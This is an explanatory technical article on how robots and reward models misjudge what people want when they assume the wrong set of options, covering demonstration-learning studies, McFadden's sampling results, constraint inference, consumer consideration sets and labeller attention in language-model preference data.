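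Suppose that moving the arm sideways tilts the cup, so the user has to make extra corrections to keep it upright. A sparser version of the demonstration leaves out some of these corrections and spills more coffee, so by comparison even a clumsy demonstration looks like an attempt to keep the coffee in the cup. If instead the arm holds the cup level by itself and the user deliberately tips it, the sparser version tips it less, and the demonstration counts as evidence that the user wants to spill the coffee. In effect, the robot infers what the user wants from what they put effort into.

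### Tests with simulated and real users

Jonnavittula and Losey first tested the algorithm on simulated people with different values of β, using four tasks:

| Task | What the person tries to do | The person's limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Lavaworld | Steer a point to a goal while avoiding lava | Sees only the area near the point |
| Cartpole | Keep a pole balanced upright | Can't change the input quickly |
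| Lander | Land a craft on the moon | Can't change the input quickly |
| Swarm | Drive three cars through obstacles | Can control only one car at a time |

The researchers compared their method with three baselines. *Ideal* was given the true choice set. *BIRL* (Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning) assumed that the person could have given any demonstration. *Noise* used only noisy deformations of the demonstrations. Each robot had a short list of possible rewards, and the researchers measured the probability it assigned to the true one and the entropy of its belief.

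The new algorithm inferred what the simulated people wanted from their imperfect demonstrations. BIRL was more confident than Ideal, while Noise and the new algorithm were more cautious, as Proposition 1 predicts. The pattern held even though the proposition assumes that people choose perfectly and these people did not. The test favours caution, though, because the researchers chose limitations that kept people from demonstrating what they wanted.

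The user study had the same design feature. Ten students at Virginia Tech used a two-axis joystick to control a robot arm with seven joints. In the first task, they dropped rubbish into a bin behind an obstacle. The arm had to rotate to get around the obstacle, but users could control only the position of its hand. In the second, they stacked a marker while the researchers added noise to the arm's motion. In the third, they carried a cup of coffee, and moving the arm across the table also tilted the cup.

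Each person gave three to five demonstrations per task. BIRL, Noise and the new algorithm then learned from these demonstrations, this time with a continuous range of possible reward weights. The researchers measured the distance between the true weights and the average of the inferred weights. They also measured regret, which is the true reward of the best possible trajectory minus that of the trajectory the robot learned.

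BIRL reproduced what people had shown, including their mistakes. Noise also did worse than the new algorithm, and Jonnavittula and Losey attribute this to Noise's lack of simpler alternatives. The new algorithm had the lowest error and regret, and its trajectories were close to the best possible. Participants also rated it significantly higher than either baseline (p < 0.01) on a seven-point survey that asked, among other things, whether the robot had learned their goal and whether they would use it again.

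These regret figures are not comparable with the gridworld ones, which were measured against a robot that knew C_H. The user study measured regret against the best possible trajectory, so its figures also include regret from mistakes the robot would have made even with the correct choice set. The study had no Ideal baseline because nobody knew exactly what each participant could do, so it can't show how much of BIRL's regret came from its choice set.

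The study shows that simpler alternatives can help when an interface prevents people from demonstrating what they want. It doesn't test people who can demonstrate what they want, for whom Proposition 3 predicts a disadvantage. The participants were students with an average age of 22, but the method is meant for elderly or disabled users. Jonnavittula and Losey add that generating the alternatives requires tuning, and that the right settings may depend on the environment.

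### Why the two papers disagree about confidence

In the gridworlds, robots that left options out tended to be overconfident, and robots that added options tended to be underconfident. Proposition 1 predicts the reverse. Both patterns are possible once the robot allows for human mistakes.

Suppose a user can deliver a cup that is empty, 90% full, 95% full or completely full. They deliver the full one, and β is 4. The robot's belief depends on which options it leaves out:

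| C_R | Belief in "keep" |
|---|---|
| 0, 0.9, 0.95, 1 (the true set) | 0.959 |
| 0.9, 0.95, 1 | 0.599 |
| 0, 1 | 0.982 |

If the empty cup is removed from the options, the robot can no longer take into account that the user avoided delivering an empty cup, so its confidence falls. Removing the two nearly full cups raises its confidence, because someone who wants to keep the coffee could easily have delivered either of them instead. The probability of a full cup under "keep" rises from 0.40 to 0.98, while under "spill" it hardly changes, from 0.017 to 0.018.

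The proof of Proposition 1 uses the fact that, for every β, extra options can't make the demonstration more probable under any candidate reward. With perfect choice, each likelihood either stays the same or falls from 1 to 0, so extra options can only eliminate candidates. With a finite β, the likelihoods shrink by different factors, and the belief depends on which shrinks most.

The log-odds formula for the coffee example applies to any option set, symmetric or not, if the midpoint m is defined as ln(Z_keep / Z_spill) / 2β. For the four cups, m is 0.607. Leaving out an option above m lowers m and makes "keep" more probable, while leaving out one below m does the opposite. Extra options can also reduce the robot's confidence by shifting the evidence toward the wrong conclusion, as when adding the half-full cup left it undecided about the limited user.

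The results may be opposite because the options left out or added differed in how closely they resembled the person's choice. Every path in the gridworlds' master set was the best one under some candidate reward, and similar rewards probably favour similar paths, so randomly omitting a path could often remove a near-duplicate of the person's choice. In Jonnavittula and Losey's simulations, BIRL added skilful trajectories that differed sharply from a clumsy demonstration. Neither paper tests this explanation.

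### What McFadden's result allows

Research on discrete choice offers a different argument for small sets, one that doesn't assume perfect choice. It dates from 1978, when McFadden showed in *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location* that a sample of the available homes could be enough to study how people choose among them.

Let D be the smaller set and π(D | c) the probability that the researcher selects D if the person chose c. The probability that the person chooses c and the researcher then selects D is

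π(D | c) · exp(β · r(c)) / Z(r, C_H)

The normalising sum Z(r, C_H) is the same for every option the person might have chosen. Dividing by the total of this expression over all the options in D therefore cancels it:

P(c | r, D) = π(D | c) · exp(β · r(c)) / Σ π(D | j) · exp(β · r(j)), summed over every j in D

The robot can use this formula without knowing all of C_H, as long as every option in D is in C_H and the robot knows how it selected D. If it adds an option that the person didn't have, the cancellation no longer works, because the person could not have chosen that option. This is why, in theory, missing options are less of a problem than added ones.

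McFadden distinguishes two conditions on how the researcher selects D. Under *positive conditioning*, if the researcher could have selected D after the actual choice, they could also have selected it after any other choice in D. The formula is then valid with the π terms included. Under *uniform conditioning*, which is stronger, the researcher is equally likely to select D whichever of its members the person chose. The π terms then cancel, and the ordinary Boltzmann formula is valid with D as the choice set.

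The stronger condition holds if the robot keeps the person's choice and adds one other option drawn at random from the rest of C_H, but not if it sorts the options into groups and adds a random option from each group the person didn't choose from. Suppose the groups are {0, 0.25, 0.5} and {0.75, 1}, the person delivers a full cup, and the robot draws 0.25 from the other group. The probability of getting the pair {0.25, 1} was 1/3, but it would have been 1/2 if the person had delivered 0.25. The correction raises the belief in "keep" from 0.953 to 0.967. That change is small, but an error like this repeats with every choice.

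Using a valid subset of the options still loses information. *Revisiting McFadden's correction factor for sampling of alternatives* (Dekker, Bansal and Huo, 2021) explains that the model learns from differences in value between the chosen option and the others, and a smaller set contains fewer of these differences. The paper cites advice to sample at least an eighth of the full set and preferably a quarter. McFadden's proof concerns estimates from large amounts of data. The paper extends his argument to Bayesian beliefs and shows that his correction minimises the expected loss of information about the quantities of interest, whatever the sample size.

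In further simulations by Crawford and colleagues, half of the people lacked one of the five options. Assuming that everyone had all five gave an error of 36%, while three methods that used only a subset, the options each person had already chosen, were off by at most 1%. *The effect of choice set misspecification on welfare measures* (Li, Adamowicz and Swait, 2015) simulated people who ruled out options that failed to meet a cutoff. Typical models that ignored or misdescribed this step underestimated welfare measures (how much people gain from a change) by 30–50%.

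A similar effect appears in real purchases of chocolate bars. Crawford and colleagues estimate that, at average levels of advertising, a one-standard-deviation increase adds 52.5 pence to the value people place on a bar if they considered every product, but 25.9 pence if they considered only bars they had bought in the previous year. The average price was 58 pence. Nobody knows which bars people considered, so this doesn't prove that the lower figure is right. But advertising can also bring a product to someone's attention, and a model that assumes everyone considered every product can count that effect as liking, as with the robot watching the shopper buy peanuts.

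All of this depends on the Boltzmann formula's property that the odds between two options don't change when others become available. McFadden warns that this property is implausible when many options are alike, such as similar homes in the same community. Robot trajectories have the same problem, because an arm can carry a cup along thousands of almost identical paths. If people treat such paths as a single option, the theory no longer guarantees that an ordinary subset is valid.

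### Do alternatives built around a demonstration qualify?

Jonnavittula and Losey's robot constructs its alternatives from the person's demonstration, so Guevara's objection that a subset of C_H is not automatically valid applies here. Each of the three kinds of alternative has to meet McFadden's conditions.

Adding noise comes closest to meeting the uniform condition. If the robot generates one alternative by adding an error that is equally likely in either direction, it is as likely to get from the demonstration to the alternative as from the alternative back to the demonstration. The pair then meets the condition as long as the person could have produced both. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) trains a neural network to score a person's input above noisy variations of it. This reasoning supports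 those comparisons only if the noise is symmetric and the person could have produced the variations.

The condition usually fails when the set contains several noisy alternatives. The demonstration tends to lie in the middle of its own variations, so the robot would have been less likely to generate the same set if it had started from a variation at the edge. Dekker and colleagues describe the same issue in studies of where people travel, when researchers favor destinations near the chosen one in their sampling. Such samples can be more informative than random ones, but they need the correction.

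Noise can also be valid and still give the robot little information. Suppose a user leaves 0.25 of the coffee in the cup, and the robot generates 0.2 and 0.3 as alternatives. The demonstration is at their midpoint, so the log-odds of "keep" are zero. The same is true at any level, because a small error is as likely to save coffee as to spill it. This may partly explain why the Noise baseline fell short in the user study. Noise is more useful when an error in either direction makes things worse, as when a tremor roughens a smooth path.

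Simpler alternatives are informative because they break the symmetry, but this also puts them outside McFadden's conditions. A robot can simplify a careful demonstration, but simplifying the result will not give back the original. The probability of generating the same pair from the simpler trajectory is therefore zero, and even positive conditioning fails. If the robot put this zero into McFadden's formula, the simpler trajectory would drop out of the sum, leaving only the demonstration, and the robot would learn nothing.

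So the method's most useful alternatives need a different justification. Jonnavittula and Losey acknowledge that they implicitly assume the demonstrations show the limits of the user's ability. That assumption is reasonable if the user is trying hard to do something difficult, but it can mislead the robot if the user wants the easy outcome and misses it by accident.

Suppose the cup tilts by itself, so keeping coffee in it takes effort, and the robot assumes that the user's only alternatives were emptier cups. If a user who could manage all five levels tries to empty the cup but slips and leaves it at 0.25, the robot wrongly counts this as evidence for "keep". It has learned something false, whereas under Proposition 3 an underestimating robot learns nothing in the worst case. The proposition doesn't cover this case because it is about a user who chooses perfectly, and such a user would have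 emptied the cup.

Putting all the demonstrations in one set, as the algorithm does, reduces this risk. Suppose the same user gives ten demonstrations and leaves the cup empty seven times, at 0.25 twice and at 0.5 once, which is about what a β of 4 would produce. If the robot built a separate set for each demonstration, the three slips would favour "keep" and the empty cups would have no effect, giving log-odds of +4, or a 98% probability of "keep". With one set of 0, 0.25 and 0.5 for all ten, the robot accounts for the fact that the user could have left more coffee each time and usually didn't, so the log-odds are −12, strongly in favour of "spill". With the full set, they would be −32.

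Crawford and colleagues found a similar tolerance in their simulations. After correcting their definition, they noted that the sets that broke the uniform condition had done no worse than one that met it. They caution that this doesn't make the error harmless. The simulations also used ten choices per person from options whose features varied, which gives much more protection than a set built from one demonstration.

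### When each recommendation holds

Both recommendations depend on one set containing the other. A large C_R rules out B3 only if it includes everything the person could have done, and a small C_R gives the guarantee in Proposition 3 only if the person could have done everything in it. Changing the number of options doesn't ensure this. For example, cutting the robot's list for the limited coffee user from all five levels to {0.25, 0.5} only turns a B2 mismatch into a B3 mismatch.

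A large C_R suits people who can produce the best option or something close to it. With a smaller set, the robot may need more demonstrations from them than necessary, as in the A1 example of the full cup. A large set is also reasonable when the options people can't produce are worse than the ones they can, because the resulting mismatch is A2.

A small C_R works better when people's limitations rule out the best options, especially if the robot will see many demonstrations, because a large set introduces the same error with each one. A set that is too small is also easier to correct, because the robot can detect the mistake when a person chooses an option outside it, while no single choice can show that a set is too large.

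If the small set always leads to A1, and the large set to A2 or B2, the gridworld averages roughly imply that the small set has lower average regret once more than about 30% of people lack the best option. The individual averages are too uncertain to treat this as a threshold, and they come from random sets rather than ones built around a demonstration. They do suggest that the choice between a large and a small set should depend more on how many users lack the best option than on a general preference for either size.

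The harm from learning too little also matters. A robot that assumes too few options mainly loses time if it can ask for more demonstrations or has a safe way to behave in the meantime. If it has to act immediately, it relies on what it already believed, which may be wrong. Proposition 3 guarantees only that the demonstration doesn't make a bad starting belief worse.

Designers can also adjust the set to the user. In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, Sagheb and Losey (2025) do this with a method that copies behaviour directly instead of inferring a reward. The robot considers every action within a radius Δ of each demonstrated action and looks for a simple policy that fits these neighbourhoods. The researchers recommend a small radius for experts, so that the robot stays close to what they showed, and a larger one for beginners. In tests with demonstrations from 20 people, the method learned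 better policies than methods that copied or discarded the demonstrated actions.

In the earlier paper, the robot assumes that the person could have taken the alternatives but preferred the demonstration. Sagheb and Losey instead treat a nearby action as one the person may have intended but failed to carry out. When a beginner spills coffee, a slightly steadier movement could be one they rejected, one they couldn't make, or the one they were aiming for. If they rejected it, it would be evidence against "keep", but if they couldn't make it, it would not be evidence either way. If they were aiming for it, it would be the behaviour to copy.

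## Finding out what the person could have chosen

Designers who have to guess C_H can choose only the direction of their error, so several groups of researchers have tried to estimate it instead. Their methods share the difficulty that a person who never takes an option may be unable to take it, may not have noticed it or may not want it, and all three can look the same to an observer.

### Impossible and improbable feedback

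The easiest check is for the robot to compare each piece of feedback with C_R and fall back on a safe policy if the person has done something outside it, as Freedman and colleagues recommend. This detects a missing option only when the person uses it, and it never detects an option that the robot has wrongly included in C_R.

A robot can check for improbable feedback as well as impossible feedback. For example, the limited coffee user wants to keep the coffee but can only leave 0 or 0.25 in the cup, while the robot assumes that all five levels are available and that β is 4. About seven of the user's first ten cups will be a quarter full. The robot's belief won't reveal the mismatch, because it reflects only how well the candidates explain the choices relative to each other, and "spill" explains them much better than "keep". But under "spill", most cups should be empty, and the probability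 of seven or more quarter-full cups out of ten is only 0.2%. Changing β doesn't raise this probability much, since the chance of a quarter-full cup under "spill" never exceeds 26%. A series of choices can therefore reveal a B2 mismatch that no single choice could.

Some robots already make a similar check. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes methods in which the robot checks how well its candidate rewards explain what the person did, and flags anything they can't explain. A flag gives the robot good reason to stop, because it shows that the model is wrong somewhere. But the error could be in the choice set, in β or in the list of candidate rewards, so the robot still doesn't know what the person wants.

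### Waiting for the person to show their options

Each demonstration shows one thing the person can do, so a robot could build C_R from demonstrations alone. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that the robot may have to wait far too long to see a bad option, such as the flipped mug.

Their Proposition 4 scales the rewards so that the worst option in C_H earns 0 and the best earns 1. The worst option then has a probability of 1/Z. The best option adds exp(β) to Z, and each of the others adds at least 1. If C_H has n options, the chance that the worst one appears in N demonstrations is therefore at most

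1 − (1 − 1/(exp(β) + n − 1))^N

In the mug example, n is 2 and β is 5, so the chance of a flip is 0.67% per demonstration. This gives the earlier figure of 29% over 50 demonstrations, and the robot would need about 450 demonstrations for a 95% chance of seeing a flip. A more reliable teacher reveals less about what else they could have done. If β is 10, the chance of seeing a flip over 50 demonstrations falls to 0.2%.

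The absence of a good option from the demonstrations is stronger evidence that the person couldn't choose it than the absence of a bad one. With a β of 4, a user who wanted to keep the coffee and could manage all five levels would have about a 1 in 24,000 chance of giving ten demonstrations without a full cup. If no full cup appears, the user almost certainly can't deliver one. The robot can only infer this if it already knows that the user wants to keep the coffee.

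### Inferring limits from a known reward

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) turns that reasoning into an algorithm. The algorithm takes demonstrations, a reward function and a model of what would be possible without restrictions. It returns a list of *constraints*, which are places, actions or features of the environment that the demonstrators had to avoid. Removing every trajectory that breaks a constraint leaves an estimate of C_H.

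With the reward fixed, constraints can make the demonstrations more probable only by shrinking Z. The best constraint therefore rules out the trajectories with the highest total probability without ruling out any that the person demonstrated. The algorithm adds constraints one at a time and stops when the next one would improve the fit by less than a set threshold.

In the coffee example, suppose the robot knows that the user wants to keep the coffee. Ruling out the three fuller cups then raises the probability of each quarter-full cup from 3% to 73%, a factor of 23. If the robot thinks the user wants to spill the coffee, the same constraint raises the probability only from 23% to 27%, so the quarter-full cups are hardly any evidence of a limit. The robot therefore has to know the reward to infer what the user could have chosen, but it also has to know what the user could have chosen to infer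 the reward.

The threshold matters because more constraints always give a better fit. Scobee and Sastry point out that if any combination of constraints is allowed, the best solution forbids everything that nobody demonstrated. C_R would then contain only the demonstrations.

In a test on a 9 by 9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations, the algorithm found constraints that had shaped the routes. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, a move that hardly anybody crossing from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right would want to make. Such a miss is fairly harmless for reward learning, because an option that nobody wants adds little to Z.

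The researchers also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm detected the obstacle, but it missed part of it and marked three squares by mistake. The researchers had learned the reward function from recordings of people doing the same walk without the obstacle. This let them learn what people wanted while knowing what people could do, then keep the reward function fixed when the obstacle was added. A robot can't observe a user with a lifelong disability before the disability, so it would have to get the reward function from somewhere else.

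The original method is exact only when actions have predictable results. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends it to actions with random results. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents a method that learns from safe demonstrations how the environment responds to actions, then generates nearby trajectories that would have earned more reward. If the demonstrator was doing as well as possible, something must have ruled those trajectories out, so the method treats them as examples of what is forbidden. Zhang and colleagues report that, in simulated robot control tasks, it inferred better constraints and produced safer behaviour than earlier methods that learn from recorded data.

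Jonnavittula and Losey's robot generates simpler alternatives and assumes the person could have produced them, whereas this robot generates better alternatives and assumes the person couldn't. Both assumptions fit someone working at the limit of their ability, but an accidental mistake can mislead either robot. For example, if a user who can deliver a full cup accidentally leaves it three-quarters full, this robot treats the full cup as forbidden.

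A robot can also infer a constraint without knowing whether to obey it. Scobee and Sastry's example is a car that never goes above 100 km/h because of a speed limit and never accelerates faster than 4 m/s² because of its engine. Both restrictions shrink the driver's choice set in the same way. But a robot that takes over in a more powerful car should keep to the speed limit and can ignore the old engine's limit. The coffee user's poor control is a limit like the engine's, and a robot that treated it as a rule would keep spilling coffee.

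A second problem is that the learned constraint can depend on the person's abilities. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues, from theory and experiments, that constraint learning recovers the *backward reachable tube*, the set of states from which failure can no longer be avoided. Researchers commonly assume that it recovers the set of failures itself. For a cup of coffee, the tube would include states where the cup is still full but tipping too fast to right. That speed depends on who is holding the cup, so a constraint learned from a slow joystick user could forbid movements that the robot could make safely.

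### Different wishes, shared limits

If the reward is unknown, comparing people who want different things can help. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) simulates a 6 by 6 grid in which one group likes walking on grass, the other likes walking on rocks, and water is forbidden to both. The algorithm receives ten routes from each group, shuffled together without labels. It repeatedly sorts the routes into groups, fits a reward to each group, and adds constraints that make all the routes more probable. Because the groups have different tastes, a square that both avoid is more likely to be forbidden than merely disliked.

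The algorithm correctly marked the water as forbidden, but also marked ordinary squares that neither group happened to visit. Shah and colleagues call the stopping threshold arguably the most critical setting. If it is too low, the algorithm marks squares that people merely disliked as walls, and if it is too high, it misses real walls. Dislike and inability are hard to tell apart even in their own result, where the fitted rewards gave water a negative value for both groups, implying that people disliked the water as well as being unable to enter it.

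On a 5 by 5 grid, the error in the inferred constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two older methods. Little of that improvement seems to come from modelling two groups, though. In a separate test over 50 runs, the error was 0.023 when the algorithm modelled two groups and 0.027 when it modelled one.

The method also relies on everybody having the same limits, which isn't true of people with different skills or disabilities. For them, it makes more sense to watch one person pursue several goals. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with simulated robots. Two robots carry an object together, and one of them has a hidden fault, such as a joint that can't turn fast enough. A third robot watches, works out the fault, then takes the healthy robot's place on a new task with obstacles.

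The watching robot has a list of possible faults (between 172 and 2,665, depending on the task) and a model of how the two carriers choose their movements. For each fault, it calculates how probable the observed movements of both carriers would be. The healthy robot's movements help identify the fault because it often compensates for its partner. With eight demonstrations from a pair of arms on mobile bases, the error in the inferred limits was 0.009 when the watching robot used both carriers' movements and 0.042 when it used only the faulty robot's.

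The table shows how often the pair then completed the new task:

| Task | No information about limits | Inferred limits | True limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rod carried in two dimensions | 51.9% | 92.6% | 96.3% |
| Two arms on fixed bases | 0% | 85.2% | 88.9% |
| Two arms on mobile bases | 25.9% | 63.0% | 70.4% |

A robot that copied the demonstrated behaviour failed on every new task. Knowing what the partner could do was useful even when none of the partner's past behaviour fitted the new situation.

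The central ambiguity that Ye and colleagues describe is a choice set problem, because an action that the partner doesn't take may be "physically infeasible or simply unnecessary". They resolve it by giving the watcher the goal of every demonstration, the model of behaviour and a list of faults that includes the right one. They tested three faults per task, all on robots. A robot learning a new task from a person has much less information, because the goal is what it is trying to learn.

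### Telling "not considered" from "not liked"

Economists usually don't know people's goals either. They have worked on the problem since at least Charles Manski's *The Structure of Random Utility Models* (1977), which treats a choice as having two stages. The person first ends up with some choice set C, with probability π(C), and then chooses from it:

P(c | r) = Σ π(C) · P(c | r, C), summed over every possible set C

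A robot can use this formula by spreading its belief over choice sets as well as rewards. Suppose it gives equal probability to the coffee user managing all five levels and managing only 0 or 0.25. After one quarter-full cup, its belief in "keep" is 0.60, between the 0.119 it would reach by assuming five levels and the 0.731 it would reach with the correct set. After seven quarter-full cups and three empty ones, it is 0.978, almost the same as the 0.982 it would have if it had known the set all along. (Since the user's set doesn't change, the robot multiplies the ten probabilities for each set before it averages over the sets.)

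This robot had only two sets to consider. Five levels of coffee allow 31 sets, and 20 options allow more than a million, so practical models need a simple rule for how sets arise. In their survey, Crawford and colleagues call this approach "integrating over" choice sets and contrast it with "differencing out", as in McFadden's result on subsets.

A rule for how choice sets arise is still an assumption. *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* (Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, 2021) shows that data can sometimes reduce how much we have to assume. If everybody considers every option, people's responses to price changes have a certain symmetry, which can break when a price change also affects what people consider.

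Suppose the two packs of peanuts in the supermarket example cost the same, and half of the shoppers who compare them pick the plain one. If the plain pack were one unit cheaper than the flashy one, 73% of those shoppers would pick it. If every shopper compares the packs, the plain pack's share rises to 73% whether the shop makes it one unit cheaper or makes the flashy pack one unit more expensive.

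Now suppose that only 20% of shoppers compare the packs, and the rest buy the flashy one out of habit. The plain pack's share starts at 10%. Cutting its price raises the share only to 15%, because most shoppers never see the new price. Raising the flashy pack's price instead might surprise people into looking around. If 60% of shoppers then compare the packs, the plain pack's share rises to 44%. The price difference is the same in both cases, so a change in how much people like each pack can't explain why one share is about three times the other. We can infer from the ratio that three times as many people compared the packs.

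To turn the ratio into actual percentages, the economist needs a fixed point, such as a price so high that everybody would look around. The argument also assumes that a price cut on the plain pack doesn't itself attract attention, as a special-offer sticker would. In a laboratory experiment, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl recovered both people's preferences and their chances of considering each item from their final choices alone.

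Other methods survey people about what they considered, or use something that affects attention but not value, such as moving a pack to eye level. All these methods need something that changes what people consider. If 20% of shoppers compared the packs regardless of the prices, the plain pack would have a 15% share after either price change. An economist could then explain the data equally well by supposing that the other 80% had also compared the packs and strongly preferred the flashy one.

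### When two explanations fit every choice

The same tie can arise with a robot. Suppose a user always leaves exactly a quarter of the coffee in the cup. Perhaps they want to keep as much coffee as possible, can only leave the cup empty or a quarter full, and always choose the better option. Or perhaps they can manage all five levels and want a quarter of a cup because they like a lot of milk. Both explanations give every quarter-full cup a probability of 1, so more demonstrations don't change the odds between them.

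But the robot has to choose between the two explanations, because its arm can deliver a full cup. It should deliver a full cup if the first explanation is right and stop at a quarter if the second is.

Noise in the choices doesn't reliably show whether a person couldn't choose an option or didn't want it. For any restricted set and reward, the full set fits almost as well with a different reward, one that keeps the values of the options in the restricted set and gives all the others a very low value. Suppose somebody can manage all five levels but values each of the three fuller cups at −3. With a β of 4, they would pick one of those cups about once in 200,000 choices. The rest of the time, they would choose between 0 and 0.25 in the same proportions as the limited user who wants to keep the coffee.

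The robot that reached 0.978 avoided this problem only because its candidates were "keep" and "spill", and neither assigns such odd values. An assumption like that can decide between the two explanations for the user who always stops at a quarter. If the robot assumes that people always want more coffee or always want less, only the first explanation is possible. If it assumes that everybody can manage all five levels, only the second is. The robot can't tell from the demonstrations which assumption is right.

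A new kind of observation can. In the table, the person always chooses perfectly.

| What the robot observes | Wants a full cup but can manage only 0 or 0.25 | Can manage every level but wants a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| More ordinary demonstrations | A quarter | A quarter |
| The person's attempt when asked for a full cup | A quarter | Full |
| A demonstration with controls that make every level easy | Full | A quarter |
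| The person's choice between videos of a full cup and a quarter-full one | Full | A quarter |

Asking for a full cup fixes the reward, so what the person delivers shows what they can do. Researchers estimate β in the same way. This works if the person cooperates and has the same limits when pursuing their own goals. Making the controls easier instead changes what the person can do, but not what they want. This is Scobee and Sastry's obstacle experiment in reverse, with the obstacle removed. Using the videos avoids the question of ability because the person only has to recognise a full cup.

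### Asking about options the person can see

Asking a person to compare two options makes the choice set explicit, whereas a demonstration leaves it implicit. With a β of 4, somebody who wants to keep the coffee will pick a full cup over a quarter-full one 95% of the time. Somebody who wants a quarter of a cup, and likes other levels less the further they are from a quarter, will pick the full cup 5% of the time. One answer therefore shifts the odds between these two preferences by a factor of about 20, whereas a thousand demonstrations left them unchanged.

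Merker and colleagues have the robot choose which comparisons to ask for based on what the person seems to have taught badly. Somebody showing a robot how to carry a mug past a laptop may keep the mug clear of the laptop but forget to keep it away from a person standing nearby. Using methods from earlier work, the robot sorts the features of the task into those the person taught well, those they taught badly and those that don't matter. It keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it learned about the badly taught ones, and assumes that the rest have almost no effect on the reward. It then asks for the comparison that it expects to reduce its uncertainty most, and tells the person which feature to look at.

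In simulations of a robot arm, discarding the misleading evidence improved the reward of the chosen trajectories by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with a standard method that kept it. In a user study, 12 people each answered ten questions for each of two tasks under four conditions. Discarding the misleading evidence and explaining the questions each improved what the robot learned (p < 0.001 for both), and doing both helped more than the two separate effects would suggest. Participants also found the explained questions easier to answer. However, the robot had an advantage because the researchers told it which feature the demonstrations had taught badly.

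A robot without that help might not protect the limited coffee user. The sorting method looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, assuming that people are inconsistent about things they aren't paying attention to. Somebody who spills three quarters of the coffee every time is consistent, so the robot could mistake their limitation for something they are carefully teaching it.

An explicit set also doesn't guarantee that the person considers everything in it. The shopper had both packs of peanuts on the shelf, and somebody watching two videos can likewise overlook the difference that matters. The explanations are meant to prevent this, but they can direct attention too narrowly. In the simulations with one badly taught feature, explained questions helped at first and then made the results worse, because the answers contained no information about how to balance that feature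 against the others. One participant wasn't sure "how much to prioritize" the feature they had been told to focus on.

Comparisons do save physical effort. On a standard workload questionnaire, participants rated the physical demand of answering explained questions at 3.8, while a separate group rated the physical demand of guiding a robot arm by hand at 31.7. Overall workload was also lower for the questions, at 17.4 against 24.2, but that difference could have been due to chance.

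These questions are about what a person prefers. Freedman and colleagues suggest another kind, in which the robot notices that a choice looks unrealistic given C_R and asks the person whether the set is right. They left this to future work, but the coffee example shows why it could be valuable. After the limited user's seven quarter-full cups and three empty ones, a robot that assumes all five levels has log-odds of −26 for "keep". Each time the user picks a full cup over an empty one in a comparison, the log-odds rise by 4, so it takes seven such answers to bring them above zero. If the user instead says they can't fill the cup beyond a quarter, and the robot believes them, it can reinterpret all ten demonstrations at once, and the log-odds rise to +4.

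## Comparisons, written answers and edits in language-model training

Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots, on several kinds of human feedback. People compare two answers and pick the better one, write answers for the model to imitate, or edit its drafts for their own use. Freedman and colleagues' five classes can describe all of these, but they tested the classes only in gridworlds. None of the language-model studies below measured how often each class occurs or how much harm it does, so the classifications here are applications of the definitions, not experimental results.

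### Two answers on a screen

Developers usually train a *reward model*, a network that scores answers, on the picks of labellers, the people who compare answers. They fit it with the Boltzmann formula for two options, known as the Bradley–Terry model, so the probability of each pick depends only on the difference between the two scores.

This choice set is explicit, and C_H and C_R normally contain the same two answers. A better answer that the labeller wasn't shown is in neither set, so it can't be c* and causes no mismatch. Suppose someone who wants to keep the coffee compares a video of an empty cup with one of a quarter-full cup. They will usually pick the quarter-full cup, and the robot will correctly count this as evidence for "keep", even though a full cup would have been better.

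Leaving an answer out of the comparisons still limits what the reward model learns. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if every rejected answer is obviously bad, the comparisons may teach a model about format or when to refuse, but not about subtle untruths. The reward model can only extrapolate when it scores kinds of answer that nobody compared.

### Differences the labeller misses

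A labeller can also read only one of the two answers and pick it. C_H then contains one answer and C_R contains two, as with the shopper who noticed one pack of peanuts. The mismatch is A2 if the answer they read was the better one and B2 if it wasn't.

Suppose one answer is worth 3 units more than the other and β is 1, so people who read both pick the better one 95% of the time. Only 20% of labellers read both, and the rest pick whichever comes first. Because the website shuffles the order, the better answer still gets most of the picks, but only 59%. A reward model that assumes everybody read both answers infers a difference of 0.37 instead of 3.

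Labellers can also read both answers and still miss what matters, such as a false claim in fluent prose. Both answers are then in C_H, so this is not strictly a choice set error, but the effect is similar. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models it like this:

log-odds of picking answer 1 = default + attention × (r₁ − r₂)

The default covers habits such as favouring the first answer. Attention replaces β, but it can vary between pairs of answers.

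The model separates two reasons for an even split of votes. The answers may be *close* (about equally good), or the difference between them may be *hidden* (large but hard to see). The Bradley–Terry model treats both as a small difference in reward. Xing argues that this is dangerous because labellers find it hard to see when an answer is subtly misleading.

Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking when the majority is right about every pair. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and there is no default. The table shows one version of it:

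| Pair | True difference | Attention | Log-odds | Better answer's share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% |

If labellers see each pair equally often, A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 64%, because B's advantage over C is so easy to see. The Bradley–Terry model then ranks answers by the share of comparisons they win, so it puts B above A.

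Collecting more votes only increases confidence in the wrong ranking. A more flexible model doesn't solve the problem either, because Xing proves that different combinations of rewards, attention and defaults can produce exactly the same votes. Even when attention is known and there is no default, the number of votes needed to tell which of two answers is better grows with the inverse square of attention, so a tenth of the attention requires about a hundred times as many votes.

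Xing looked for signs of uneven attention on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. If a single score for each model explains the votes, model A's log-odds lead over model C must equal A's lead over model B plus B's lead over C. In the table, A leads C by 0.4, but the other two leads add up to 2.4.

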